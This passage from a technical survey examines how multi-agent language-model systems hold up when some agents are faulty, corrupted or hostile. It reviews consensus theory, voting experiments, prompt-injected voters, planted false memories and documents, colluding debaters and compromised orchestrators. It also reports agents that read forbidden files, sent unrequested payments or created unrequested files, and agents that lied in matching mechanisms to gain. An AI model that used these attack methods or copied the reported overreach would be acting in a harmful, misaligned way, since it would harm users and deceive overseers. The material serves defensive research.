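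No such test exists for an open question, such as whether a legal argument is sound. The agents have to use their own judgement, so honest agents can approve a bad proposal or reject a good one. Suppose that a group of four has one faulty member and needs three approvals, and that each honest agent judges a proposal correctly 80% of the time. If a faulty leader proposes a wrong answer and approves it, the proposal passes when at least two of the three honest agents also approve it. This happens 10.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all make the same mistakes. If an honest leader proposes the right answer and the faulty agent refuses to approve it, both of the other honest agents have to approve it. With independent errors, the proposal passes only 64% of the time.

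The one-third limit does not cover these errors, because the proofs assume that honest agents follow every step correctly. Language models running a protocol themselves may also miscount votes or skip steps, which is a reason to have ordinary code count the votes and run the steps. Castro and Liskov add that replication helps little if the servers' failures are strongly correlated, since a group is then about as likely to exceed its fault limit as a single server is to fail. They suggest using different software, settings and administrators, which for language models would mean different models and sources of information.

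### Stricter validity conditions

A protocol could satisfy agreement by always deciding "no", so proofs also require validity, which links the decision to what the honest agents proposed. Validity usually only requires that if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on it. If even one of them differs, any decision is allowed. This is harmless when there are only two options, because honest agents that disagree have proposed both. With more options, the group could adopt an answer that only faulty agents proposed.

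*Strong validity* rules this out by requiring the decision to be some honest agent's value. It needs more agents when there are more options. With four agents and four options, three honest agents might each choose a different option and the faulty agent might choose the fourth. Each option then has one vote, and the group cannot tell which vote came from the faulty agent. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) recounts that *m* options generally require *n* > *mf*. Tolerating three faults takes at least 10 agents with two or three options and 13 with four.

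Free-text questions have no fixed list of options, so no group is large enough to guarantee strong validity for every possible set of answers. The requirement is easier to meet when honest agents tend to agree. Any answer with more than *f* supporters must have at least one honest supporter, so the group can safely choose one of these answers if any exist.

Xu and colleagues go further and require the honest agents' most common answer, which they call *voting validity*. Their protocol has every agent broadcast its vote, wait for the others and propose the answer that is ahead in its own tally. An agent decides when at least *n* − *f* agents have proposed the same answer. Suppose that *A* honest agents support the leading answer, *B* support the runner-up and *C* support anything else. The protocol works if *A* − *B* > *f*, because the faulty agents can all vote for the runner-up. If all *f*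 faults are present, *A* equals *n* − *f* − *B* − *C*, and the full requirement becomes

*n* > 3*f* and *n* > 2*f* + 2*B* + *C*.

The second condition matches the limit for a trusted counter in the last section, where the majority choice also survives only if its lead among honest votes is greater than the number of corrupted votes. Removing the trusted counter adds only the first condition. This lowers the tolerable share of faulty agents from just under one half to just under one third when the honest agents are unanimous, but may make no difference when they are badly divided. Xu and colleagues find that the second condition is the same for crash faults, because an agent can vote for the runner-up and then crash, and the others still count its vote.

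In their example, three of ten agents are faulty, and the seven honest agents split their votes 3–2–1–1. If the faulty agents all vote for the runner-up, it wins five votes to three. The honest agents can't detect this because they don't know which votes are faulty, so they can't tell how large the honest lead was.

Xu and colleagues therefore offer a cautious version, in which an agent proposes an answer only if that answer leads by more than *f* votes in the agent's own tally. The honest agents must then prefer that answer, since *f* faulty votes can't account for the whole lead. But if the margin is smaller, the group may never decide. The next table shows what three colluders in a group of ten agents can do to each version.

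| Honest votes | Total after the attack | Standard version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2–1–1 | 3–5–1–1 | wrong answer | wrong answer blocked, no decision |
| 5–2 | 5–5 | no guarantee | no decision |
| 5–1–1 | 5–4–1 | right answer | no decision |
| 7–0 | 7–3 | right answer | right answer |

"Right" in this table means only that the decision matches the honest agents' most common answer, which may be mistaken. To guarantee a decision, the cautious version needs an honest lead of more than 2*f*, which is at least seven votes in this group, so all the honest agents have to agree. Xu and colleagues suggest holding several rounds so that agents whose preferred answer has little support can reconsider. This makes a decision more likely, but an agent that switches to a more popular answer just to end the deadlock adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

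## Experiments with faulty voters among language models

The theorems in the earlier sections take the voters' accuracy and the pattern of faults as given. Experiments with language models can measure both, and have revealed problems that the theorems leave out, such as how to count answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

### Groups with random voters

Zhao and colleagues made an early direct comparison of voting and leadership. They had surveyed 52 systems and found little variety in how groups decide. Leaders went by many names, including judge, critic, planner and commander. The systems that voted all used plurality or its stricter versions, absolute majority and unanimity. None used ranked ballots, although these are common in human elections.

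The researchers built a voting module called GEDI and tested ten decision methods. Three used a leader: an agent picked at random, an informed leader, and an informed leader that received random ballots. The others were range voting, plurality, Bucklin, Borda, instant runoff, minimax and ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from most to least lopsided, skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

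Each group consisted of ten copies of one model, and each copy ranked the possible answers without seeing the other rankings. The experiments covered eight models and three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options per question), and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on MMLU.

| Model | Random agent | Informed leader | Plurality | Range voting |
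|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 61.7% | 54.3% | 64.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0% | 36.5% | 45.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 72.8% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 71.3% |

Plurality voting was at most 0.4 points worse than a random agent on any test, but an informed leader was sometimes much worse. For example, Llama 3 8B lost 13.4 points on ARC-Challenge when one copy read the others' ballots and decided. Small models also handled numerical scores badly, which hurt range voting.

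The gains from voting were often tiny. If ten agents were each right 72.8% of the time and made independent errors, spread evenly over three wrong options, a plurality vote would be right about 99% of the time. The ten copies of Qwen reached 72.9%, so they must have made mostly the same mistakes. Three agents usually gave most of the benefit.

In experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhao and colleagues replaced the ten voters one at a time with agents that voted at random. Under most voting rules, accuracy held up until about four voters had been replaced, then declined towards 25%, the level of guessing. Plurality did at least as well as the more elaborate rules, which surprised the researchers.

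The decline starts at four faulty voters, earlier than it would if the working voters all chose the right answer. In that case, four working voters would still beat six random ones about 97% of the time, because random votes rarely concentrate on one wrong option. The early losses presumably came from questions on which the working copies were already divided.

The informed-leader method was the first to collapse when the leader failed, so the practical risk depends on which agent breaks. Suppose one of the 11 agents in the GPT-4 group (ten voters and a leader) starts answering at random, with each equally likely to fail. The faulty agent is the leader 9% of the time, so expected accuracy falls from 82% to about 77%, even if a working leader completely ignores a bad ballot. A plurality vote loses almost no accuracy when one of its ten voters answers at random.

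Borda, ranked pairs and the informed leader did better than plurality at keeping wrong answers out of the group's top few choices. This could be useful if a person or a stronger model makes the final choice from a shortlist.

The study is a limited test of fault tolerance. It used models that are long outdated, formed each group from copies of a single model, and tested only random faults. Colluding voters would do more harm than randomly faulty ones, especially under the Borda count.

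### Later comparisons without injected faults

Two later studies compared more decision methods, though neither added faulty agents. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) had three agents with different expert personas discuss a question and decide by one of seven procedures. Four were votes, in which agents either picked one answer, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked. In the other three, the discussion continued until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agreed. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B and omits approval voting.

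| Benchmark | Type of task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, among which they count SQuAD 2.0. The recommendation for voting is based on only two of three benchmarks, since StrategyQA shows no real difference. Some of the smaller gaps may also be noise, because results often varied by two or three points between runs.

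Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because the agents tended to approve every answer, which led to ties. The cause was agreeableness rather than a fault, so a rule that works for people can fail with language models for reasons unrelated to its breakdown point. Longer discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy, while adding agents slightly increased it.

*AgentCDM* repeated most of GEDI's comparison with five models and again found almost no difference between the usual methods. Averaged over three benchmarks, a single agent scored 65.9%, plurality 65.8% and an informed leader 66.0%. *AgentCDM* then had the leader follow a procedure from intelligence analysis, in which it lists competing hypotheses, checks each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Instructions alone raised the average to 67.9%,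 and a leader trained in the procedure reached 77.5%.

This is the best result for a leader in any of these comparisons, but the gain came mostly from groups with weak workers. When the workers were copies of Mistral 7B, the trained leader scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro and plurality voting scored 32.0%. With GPT-4 workers, the trained leader scored 71.0% and an untrained GPT-4 leader scored 71.2%. The trained leader may therefore have been answering many questions itself instead of combining other agents' answers well. The study also assumes that all the agents cooperate, so a persuasive liar could be a bigger problem for this leader than the results suggest.

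### Hostile voters on both sides of one half

The experiments in *The Consensus Trap* included hostile voters. Each group had five copies of one model, and the researchers corrupted between one and four of them by adding a sentence to their copy of the question. The sentence confidently recommended a wrong answer, which was the same for all the corrupted agents. The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks of mathematics, logical deduction and tracking objects as they change places.

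The experiment compared plurality with the turn-taking method described earlier. In turn-taking, each agent reads the shared text so far and adds at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) before the next takes over. The group writes five such texts and then votes on the texts' final answers. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Two corrupted: voting | Two corrupted: taking turns | Three corrupted: voting | Three corrupted: taking turns |
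|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 15.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91.1% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 24.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 88.7% | 94.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.3% | 77.8% | 41.4% | 58.1% |
| All five | 86.1% | 86.3% | 46.2% | 74.2% |

Voting and taking turns were also about equally accurate with one corrupted agent, at about 91%. With four corrupted agents, voting was right 35% of the time and taking turns 57%. Voting's accuracy dropped sharply between two and three corrupted agents, which fits the rule that counting final answers is reliable only when fewer than half of the agents are faulty.

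Voting did not always fail, because some corrupted agents ignored the bad advice. Even when all five copies of Qwen3 received it, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama 3.3. An attacker can therefore control fewer votes than the number of agents it has reached.

In one case, with a corrupted minority of two copies of Qwen2.5 Coder, accuracy on a set of algebra questions was 81.2% when the agents voted but 64.1% when they took turns. A likely reason is that a corrupted voter affects only one vote, whereas a corrupted agent that takes turns writes part of all five texts.

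The researchers also measured how the balance shifted as a text grew. On 32 algebra questions, they stopped after each turn and had an uncorrupted copy of Llama 3.3 score the right answer against the attacker's. With three corrupted agents out of five, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.352 on average, and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. A full round therefore added

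2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56,

which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Corrupted agents seem to have had trouble arguing against a correct calculation that was already on the page.

A cleverer attacker might do better than the corrupted agents, which had one fixed instruction and no strategy for discrediting the honest ones, such as inserting a false "correction" of a correct step. *The Consensus Trap* leaves adaptive attackers to future work. When the researchers changed the advice to a command, taking turns still helped, but how much depended on the model.

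Ordinary debate, in which agents write complete answers, read each other's and revise, was much less effective. Compared with plain voting, it lost 5.2 points on average when a minority of agents was corrupted and gained only 4.0 when a majority was. It also allowed twice as much text. In a debate, an agent has already committed to an answer before it sees an objection, and the honest agents have to read several confident wrong answers. On the researchers' hardware, taking turns needed only about 10% more time than voting.

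Adding texts helps only if each is likely enough to be right. In a test with the stronger attack, increasing the number of shared texts from one to 40 raised average accuracy when three agents were corrupted but lowered it when four were, which is consistent with Condorcet's theorem.

### Counting answers in free text

In most of these experiments the answer is a letter or a number, so a program can easily count matching answers. Free text is harder to count because agents can word the same answer differently. Three honest agents who agree may get one vote each for their three wordings, while two corrupted agents repeat the same sentence and win 2–1–1–1. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the "consistent minority effect" and measured it in a system that uses voting to guard against false memories.

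An assistant answers employees' questions from a store of saved notes. An attacker who can use the assistant plants a false note, such as a wrong limit on expenses. To reduce the risk, the assistant answers each question five times, each time using a different random sample of five relevant notes, and takes a vote. The five runs are the voters, and a run is faulty if its sample includes the false note.

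With ten genuine notes and one false one, each run has a 5/11 chance of being faulty. If the program counts answers by meaning, the false answer gets a majority only if at least three runs are faulty, which happens 41.5% of the time. If the program counts identical strings and every honest answer is worded differently, two faulty runs with the same wording are enough for the false answer to win, which happens 75% of the time.

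Sharma counted the same answers to 15 questions in both ways. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program compared strings, and 13.3% when another model first classified each answer as correct, malicious or neither and the program counted these verdicts. The direction of this result is convincing, but 15 questions are too few to measure the size of the effect. In 450 further trials with verdicts, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time, close to the calculated limit. Sharma did not repeat the string comparison on this scale.

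More genuine notes make the vote safer. When the assistant drew its samples from 20 notes, one of them false, the limit fell to 10.4% and the measured rate to 8.0%. Adding false notes raised the attacker's success rate, which reached 92.7% with three in the smaller store.

A working system could not copy the verdicts directly, because a judge that can recognise a malicious answer could discard it without a vote. The system could instead use a model to group answers by meaning without determining which group is right. That model becomes part of the vote counter, so its errors limit the reliability of the result. Where the question allows it, requiring a short answer in a fixed format is simpler and lets ordinary code count the votes.

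### Votes weighted by past performance

A group can also give more weight to agents that have done well before. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the group's answer with a reward *r* between −1 and 1, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. It then updates the agent's credibility:

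new credibility = old credibility × (1 + *η* × contribution × *r*),

where *η* sets the speed of learning. For example, if *η* is 0.5 and an agent contributed 0.4 to an answer with a reward of −1, its credibility falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Four more such failures reduce it to 0.16. An honest agent that the others outvoted contributed little to the wrong answer, so it loses little.

This is why the method can work even when most agents are hostile. The hostile majority wins the first few votes, the judge marks those answers as wrong, and the agents that gave them lose influence. The method can exceed the one-half barrier because it stops treating the agents alike, but it needs the judge to tell them apart.

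In the main experiments, three of five agents tried to introduce subtle errors. A coordinating model, which the researchers assumed was trustworthy, received the agents' answers and credibility scores and wrote the final answer. It therefore acted as a leader with a record of its advisers' past performance. Adding the scores improved accuracy in nearly every test, for example by 10.5 points to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 7B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% as the number of hostile agents varied from one to four, while the same coordinator without the scores never exceeded 24%.

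The benefit was smaller, 2 to 6 points on the three tests with definite answers, when agents did not communicate and the system combined their answers by a formula. Plain plurality beat the credibility method on GSM8K, even though most agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion, and that errors in estimating contributions could give weight to the wrong agents.

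The quality of the feedback matters most. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini was too unreliable on programming problems, where the credibility method scored 12% to 16%, compared with 32% for a single agent before discussion. The researchers acknowledge that a judge good enough to make the method work might do better by answering the questions itself. The case for credibility scores is stronger when feedback is objective and easy to obtain, such as the result of a software test or the outcome of a forecast event. The tests also did not include hostile agents that tried to build up a good record before attacking.

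### Agents that vote strategically

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether language models cast false ballots when it would benefit them. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff or Copeland voting. The model sees its own preferences and the other voters' ballots. A false ballot could get it a better result in only half of the elections.

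The second half matters because a model that misreports at random will sometimes succeed by luck. In elections where manipulation is possible, a random valid ballot improves the result 22% of the time. The benchmark also varies the instructions, such as asking the model to be honest or telling it to get the best outcome for itself. So far, the researchers have published only baselines like the 22% figure and no results for language models, so it is unknown how often models vote strategically under these rules.

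The closest evidence comes from matching, where a procedure assigns participants to places based on their stated preferences. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly told the truth under two procedures that never reward lying. Under the "Boston" mechanism, which sometimes rewards it, agents that misreported got places they preferred. Under another procedure, lying could help but good lies were harder to find, and many agents that lied ended up worse off. The agents had complete information about preferences and places, which makes manipulation easier than usual. Still, a designer should probably not count on language models to vote honestly when they have a stake in the result and can see the other ballots.

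### Voting on every step of a long task

On a long task, a group may have to make thousands of decisions, any one of which can ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having agents vote on every step, much as Lyons and Vanderkulk did with the modules of a computer.

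Under their rule, the system collects answers one at a time and stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It therefore collects few votes on easy steps and more on steps where the answers conflict.

The error rate follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and let *a* be the number of wrong votes in it. Its probability is *p*^(*a* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*a*. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^(*a* + *k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *a*. The same ratio must then hold between the total probabilities of a right and a wrong decision, so the vote is right with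 probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote fails about once in 970,000 decisions and uses 3.06 answers on average. A majority vote of five always uses five answers and fails about once in 100,000 decisions.

A task with *s* steps succeeds if every vote is right, which has probability

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]^(−*s*).

When failures are rare, the chance of failing somewhere is roughly *s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. Raising *k* by one divides this by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 for an agent that is right 99% of the time. One extra vote of lead therefore allows a task 99 times as long at the same risk. This is why *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target probability of success *t*, the exact requirement is

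*k* ≥ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

The table shows the smallest lead that gives a 95% chance of completing the whole task.

| Accuracy per vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1). A million-step task would need about 210 votes per step at 60% accuracy, compared with three at 99.9%. Voting can make a weak agent reliable in theory, but using a better agent may be far cheaper.

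Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. With *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly.

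The model did not have to plan, and every step had one right answer in a fixed format. The result shows that voting can correct occasional errors in a well-defined procedure. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as research or negotiation, where the steps are harder to separate and check.

Even in this uniform task, the errors were not completely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Their system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confusion. This reduced the number of shared errors.

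A single misleading step can make the method fail. If the model is right only 40% of the time on one step and the wrong votes agree, voting until one answer leads by three gives the right answer 23% of the time. The whole task then has at most a 23% chance of success, however reliable the other steps are. Raising the required lead to six reduces this to 8%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing does not cause every agent to make the same mistake.

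Errors can also enter between votes, when one agent passes its work to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that over a million steps, the rate of loss at each hand-off has to be about one in a million or lower, as does the failure rate of each vote. If a hand-off dropped something essential once in 100,000 times, the chance of completing a million steps would be about 0.005%, even with perfect voting. The puzzle largely avoids this problem because each agent passes on the exact position of every disk. An agent that summarises a long document or a half-finished program for the next agent can leave out something essential.

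## Experiments with faulty workers and faulty leaders

The voters in the last section all did the same job. In many systems, one agent assigns the work, others carry it out and another decides, so the same fault can be harmless in one place and make the whole system fail in another. Experiments can therefore seem to contradict each other when they put faults in different places. One experiment made a single worker unreliable while other agents attempted the same task, and hierarchical teams lost less accuracy than teams with any other structure. Another damaged messages, mostly on the only route from a worker to its supervisor, and hierarchical teams completed only 3.2% of their tasks.

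### One faulty worker

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares six systems of two to five agents. In the linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next. In the flat systems, agents talk to each other as equals. In the hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent directs or judges the others.

| Structure | System | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output |
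|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | code engineer | test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | coder | tester |
| Flat | Camel | assistant | user |
| Flat | SPP | programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | debater | judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | solver | critic |

The researchers either rewrote a worker's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or left the worker unchanged and edited its messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each one. The teams of agents wrote code, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

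On average, scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. This ranking held for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and for both kinds of fault. The size of the losses is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two methods.

In these tests, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a debater or solver, and never the judge. The result therefore shows that a sound leader can correct a faulty worker, but it is not evidence that hierarchies tolerate faulty leaders.

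Even the benefit of a sound leader may depend heavily on duplicated work. The researchers attribute the result to the higher-level agent seeing several answers to the same subtask from different agents. In a linear system only one agent writes the code, so a tester that finds a bug has no other version to choose. The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical systems. Faults reduced performance by 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation, and one linear and one flat system did only programming.

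Obvious faults often did less harm than subtle ones. Syntax errors were easier to catch than code that ran but did the wrong thing. When the researchers raised the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. These corrections sometimes also fixed the worker's own mistakes. But a false comment saying that a bug had been corrected could lead all six systems to accept faulty code.

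Two defences recovered most of the losses in the linear Self-collaboration system. The researchers told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. With a faulty coder, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, close to the 76.2% the system achieved without faults. But the inspector can rewrite every message, so a faulty inspector could do as much damage as a faulty leader, though the researchers didn't test this.

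### Several colluding debaters

*MADBench* tests a sound leader against more than one hostile agent. An orchestrator sends a question to five debaters, which answer it, read each other's answers and revise their own once. The orchestrator then reads the revised answers and decides. The earlier figure of 28.30% came from a test in which three debaters colluded and every agent ran on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues repeated that test with newer models.

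| Model used for all agents | Correct answers that turned wrong | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.30% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.90% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.28% | 7% |

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a sound leader that read the arguments did much better than a plain vote count would have. The researchers did not run a vote, but the three colluders would have won one nearly every time.

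The improvement with newer models is harder to interpret because the attackers changed along with the leader. GPT-6 Astra may be better at spotting false arguments, or less willing to make them when told to. The samples are also small, as the percentages correspond to 15 of 53 tasks for GPT-4o, 4 of 58 for GPT-5 and 2 of 61 for GPT-6 Astra.

With GPT-4o, accuracy declined gradually as the number of attackers grew. The next table shows the share of correct answers that turned wrong.

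| Hostile debaters | Colluding on one wrong answer | Choosing wrong answers independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 of 5 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Accuracy does not drop sharply when the share of hostile agents reaches one half, unlike in the voting experiments in *The Consensus Trap*. The drawback is that hostile agents can do some damage below that share. A single hostile debater turned about one in seven correct answers wrong, although it could never outvote four honest agents that agreed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When three hostile debaters pursued other goals, such as causing an unauthorised action, between 1.89% and 3.77% of the answers still turned wrong.

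Three attackers that sent different answers to different debaters did the least damage, lowering accuracy by 5.66%. This tactic, called equivocation, is a serious threat when each agent keeps its own tally, but here one orchestrator makes the decision, and contradictory answers weaken the case for any single wrong answer.

At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate, so most of the damage must have happened when the orchestrator made its decision. In one task, the question was which film had earned the most worldwide. Three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*, and the two honest debaters, which had first said *Avatar*, became unsure. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the three agents' agreement. In another run, three attackers without a shared target all ended up naming *Titanic*, but the orchestrator chose *Avatar*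 because the evidence for it was better. Adding a second or third round of debate made little difference.

### Honest debaters with false evidence

A worker can also be honest but misinformed. Liu and colleagues placed fabricated documents in the collections that three of the five debaters searched. The group's final answer was then wrong on 60.38% of the factual questions it had previously got right, about twice the rate for three colluders. An honest agent quoting a document it found may be more convincing than a lying agent that has to invent its sources, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

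A single agent with the same false documents was wrong on about 82% of its questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that debate reduced the attack's effect, which is true compared with relying on an agent that is certain to see the documents. But only three of the five debaters saw them. One of the five picked at random and answering alone would have been wrong about 49% of the time (0.6 × 82%), assuming that agents with clean documents rarely erred. By this estimate, debating was worse than picking a debater at random.

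A leader that weighs evidence therefore needs some evidence that the attacker cannot reach. In one successful case, the three misinformed debaters named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. The other two had the original news coverage, and the orchestrator sided with them after one reported that its search results did not support the rival claim.

### Actions that need no majority

Combining five answers into one can filter out errors, but agents also read files, send messages and make payments while they work. These actions take effect even if the group's final answer is right. Liu and colleagues found that debate often made unauthorised actions more common. In office tasks where an attacker wanted the system to read a forbidden file, a single agent read it in about 50% of runs and a group did so in 96.43%.

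Simple arithmetic could account for nearly all of this increase. Any of the five debaters can read a file without the others' consent. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

Adding agents therefore makes wrong answers less likely but forbidden actions more likely. A wrong answer needs support from several agents or from the leader, while any single agent with the necessary permissions can take a forbidden action.

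Only the orchestrator could change files or make payments, yet unauthorised changes also rose, from about 64% to 78.57%, when the attacker aimed for them. Discussion itself can cause such changes. In one task, the user wanted only to update an address. A single agent read an unrelated bill but did not act on it. In the group, two of the five debaters at first recommended paying the bill, all five recommended it after one round of debate, and the orchestrator sent the money.

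Honest agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker's prompting. In two runs that ended with the right answer, the orchestrator created a file that nobody had requested, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. A sensible precaution is to have ordinary code check each action against a list of what the task allows, because a vote on the final answer comes too late to prevent the action.

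### A sound leader under pressure from its peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily advisers can mislead an honest leader. Five peers each give an answer and a reason to a representative agent, which then decides. Between zero and five of the peers argue for the same wrong option. The table shows the representative's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and on questions from a social bias test that include the evidence needed to answer them.

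| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | GPT-4o, social questions | o4-mini, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 59.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 51.6% | 71.7% |

On the social questions, one or two misleading peers made little difference to accuracy, but it fell steeply once misleading peers were a majority. GPT-4o was still right 79.2% of the time against three misleading peers, whereas counting the peers' answers would always have given a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues did not test voting, but the pattern agrees with *MADBench*.

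The results look worse when compared with a leader that ignores its peers. GPT-4o answered about 99% of the social questions correctly on its own, so five misleading peers made it abandon nearly half of the answers it would have got right. On the science and mathematics questions, its accuracy alone was 46.8%. Consulting five honest peers raised this by 7 points, and consulting five misleading ones lowered it by 27. If those were the only two possibilities, consulting peers would improve accuracy on average only if the chance that they were all misleading was below about 21%.

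The instructions probably made the representative rely too heavily on the other agents. They told it to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons. A representative that first worked out its own answer might be misled less often. The test with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, suggests that reasoning helps but isn't enough.

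Both the style of the bad advice and the number of agents giving it mattered. When a single misleading peer expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 points on social questions with clear evidence. Misleading advice from stronger models also lowered accuracy more. On a test of whether a task requires an external tool, Qwen2.5 14B was right 39% of the time against three misleading copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, but 9% against three misleading copies of itself.

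Appeals to expertise or logic barely affected the smaller Qwen model, but they reduced the accuracy of the larger one in some tests. These tactics cannot affect a plain vote because it does not use the arguments. A designer who wants the leader to read the arguments could reduce the risk by setting the same length limit for every adviser.

### Faulty leaders

When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator instead of the debaters, every previously correct answer turned wrong. This 100% failure rate shows that GPT-4o obeyed the attacker's instruction, though newer models might sometimes refuse. It is little evidence of how well the debate worked, because the orchestrator in this attack ignores the debaters.

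Suppose instead that an attacker compromises one of the six agents at random. The expected share of correct answers that turn wrong is then

(100% + 5 × 14.81%)/6 = 29%.

The orchestrator accounts for more than half of this expected damage. An attacker who can choose a target will choose the orchestrator, so money spent on protecting agents should not be divided equally among them.

Less extreme faults in higher-level agents do less damage. The study of linear, flat and hierarchical teams includes a small extra test in which the researchers corrupted the agents that assign work. In Camel, programming accuracy was 25.3% with a faulty task-giver and 29.3% with a faulty worker. In MetaGPT, the figures were 22.0% and 26.8%. Accuracy was lower with a faulty task-giver in both systems, but the gaps amount to only about seven or eight of the 164 problems.

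A leader may also be weak without being hostile. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company in a web research task. For each of the three companies tested, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Anthropic's models even did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers (42%) than with strong models in every role (32%).

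This result is compatible with the finding that a compromised orchestrator ruins the whole system's output. An orchestrator of modest ability can still pass on good work from its workers, but not if it ignores them, as Zhao and colleagues' informed leader did when it answered at random. Studies of working systems also often trace failures to the orchestrator, although it handles every task and so has more opportunities to make mistakes.

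### Errors that nobody injected

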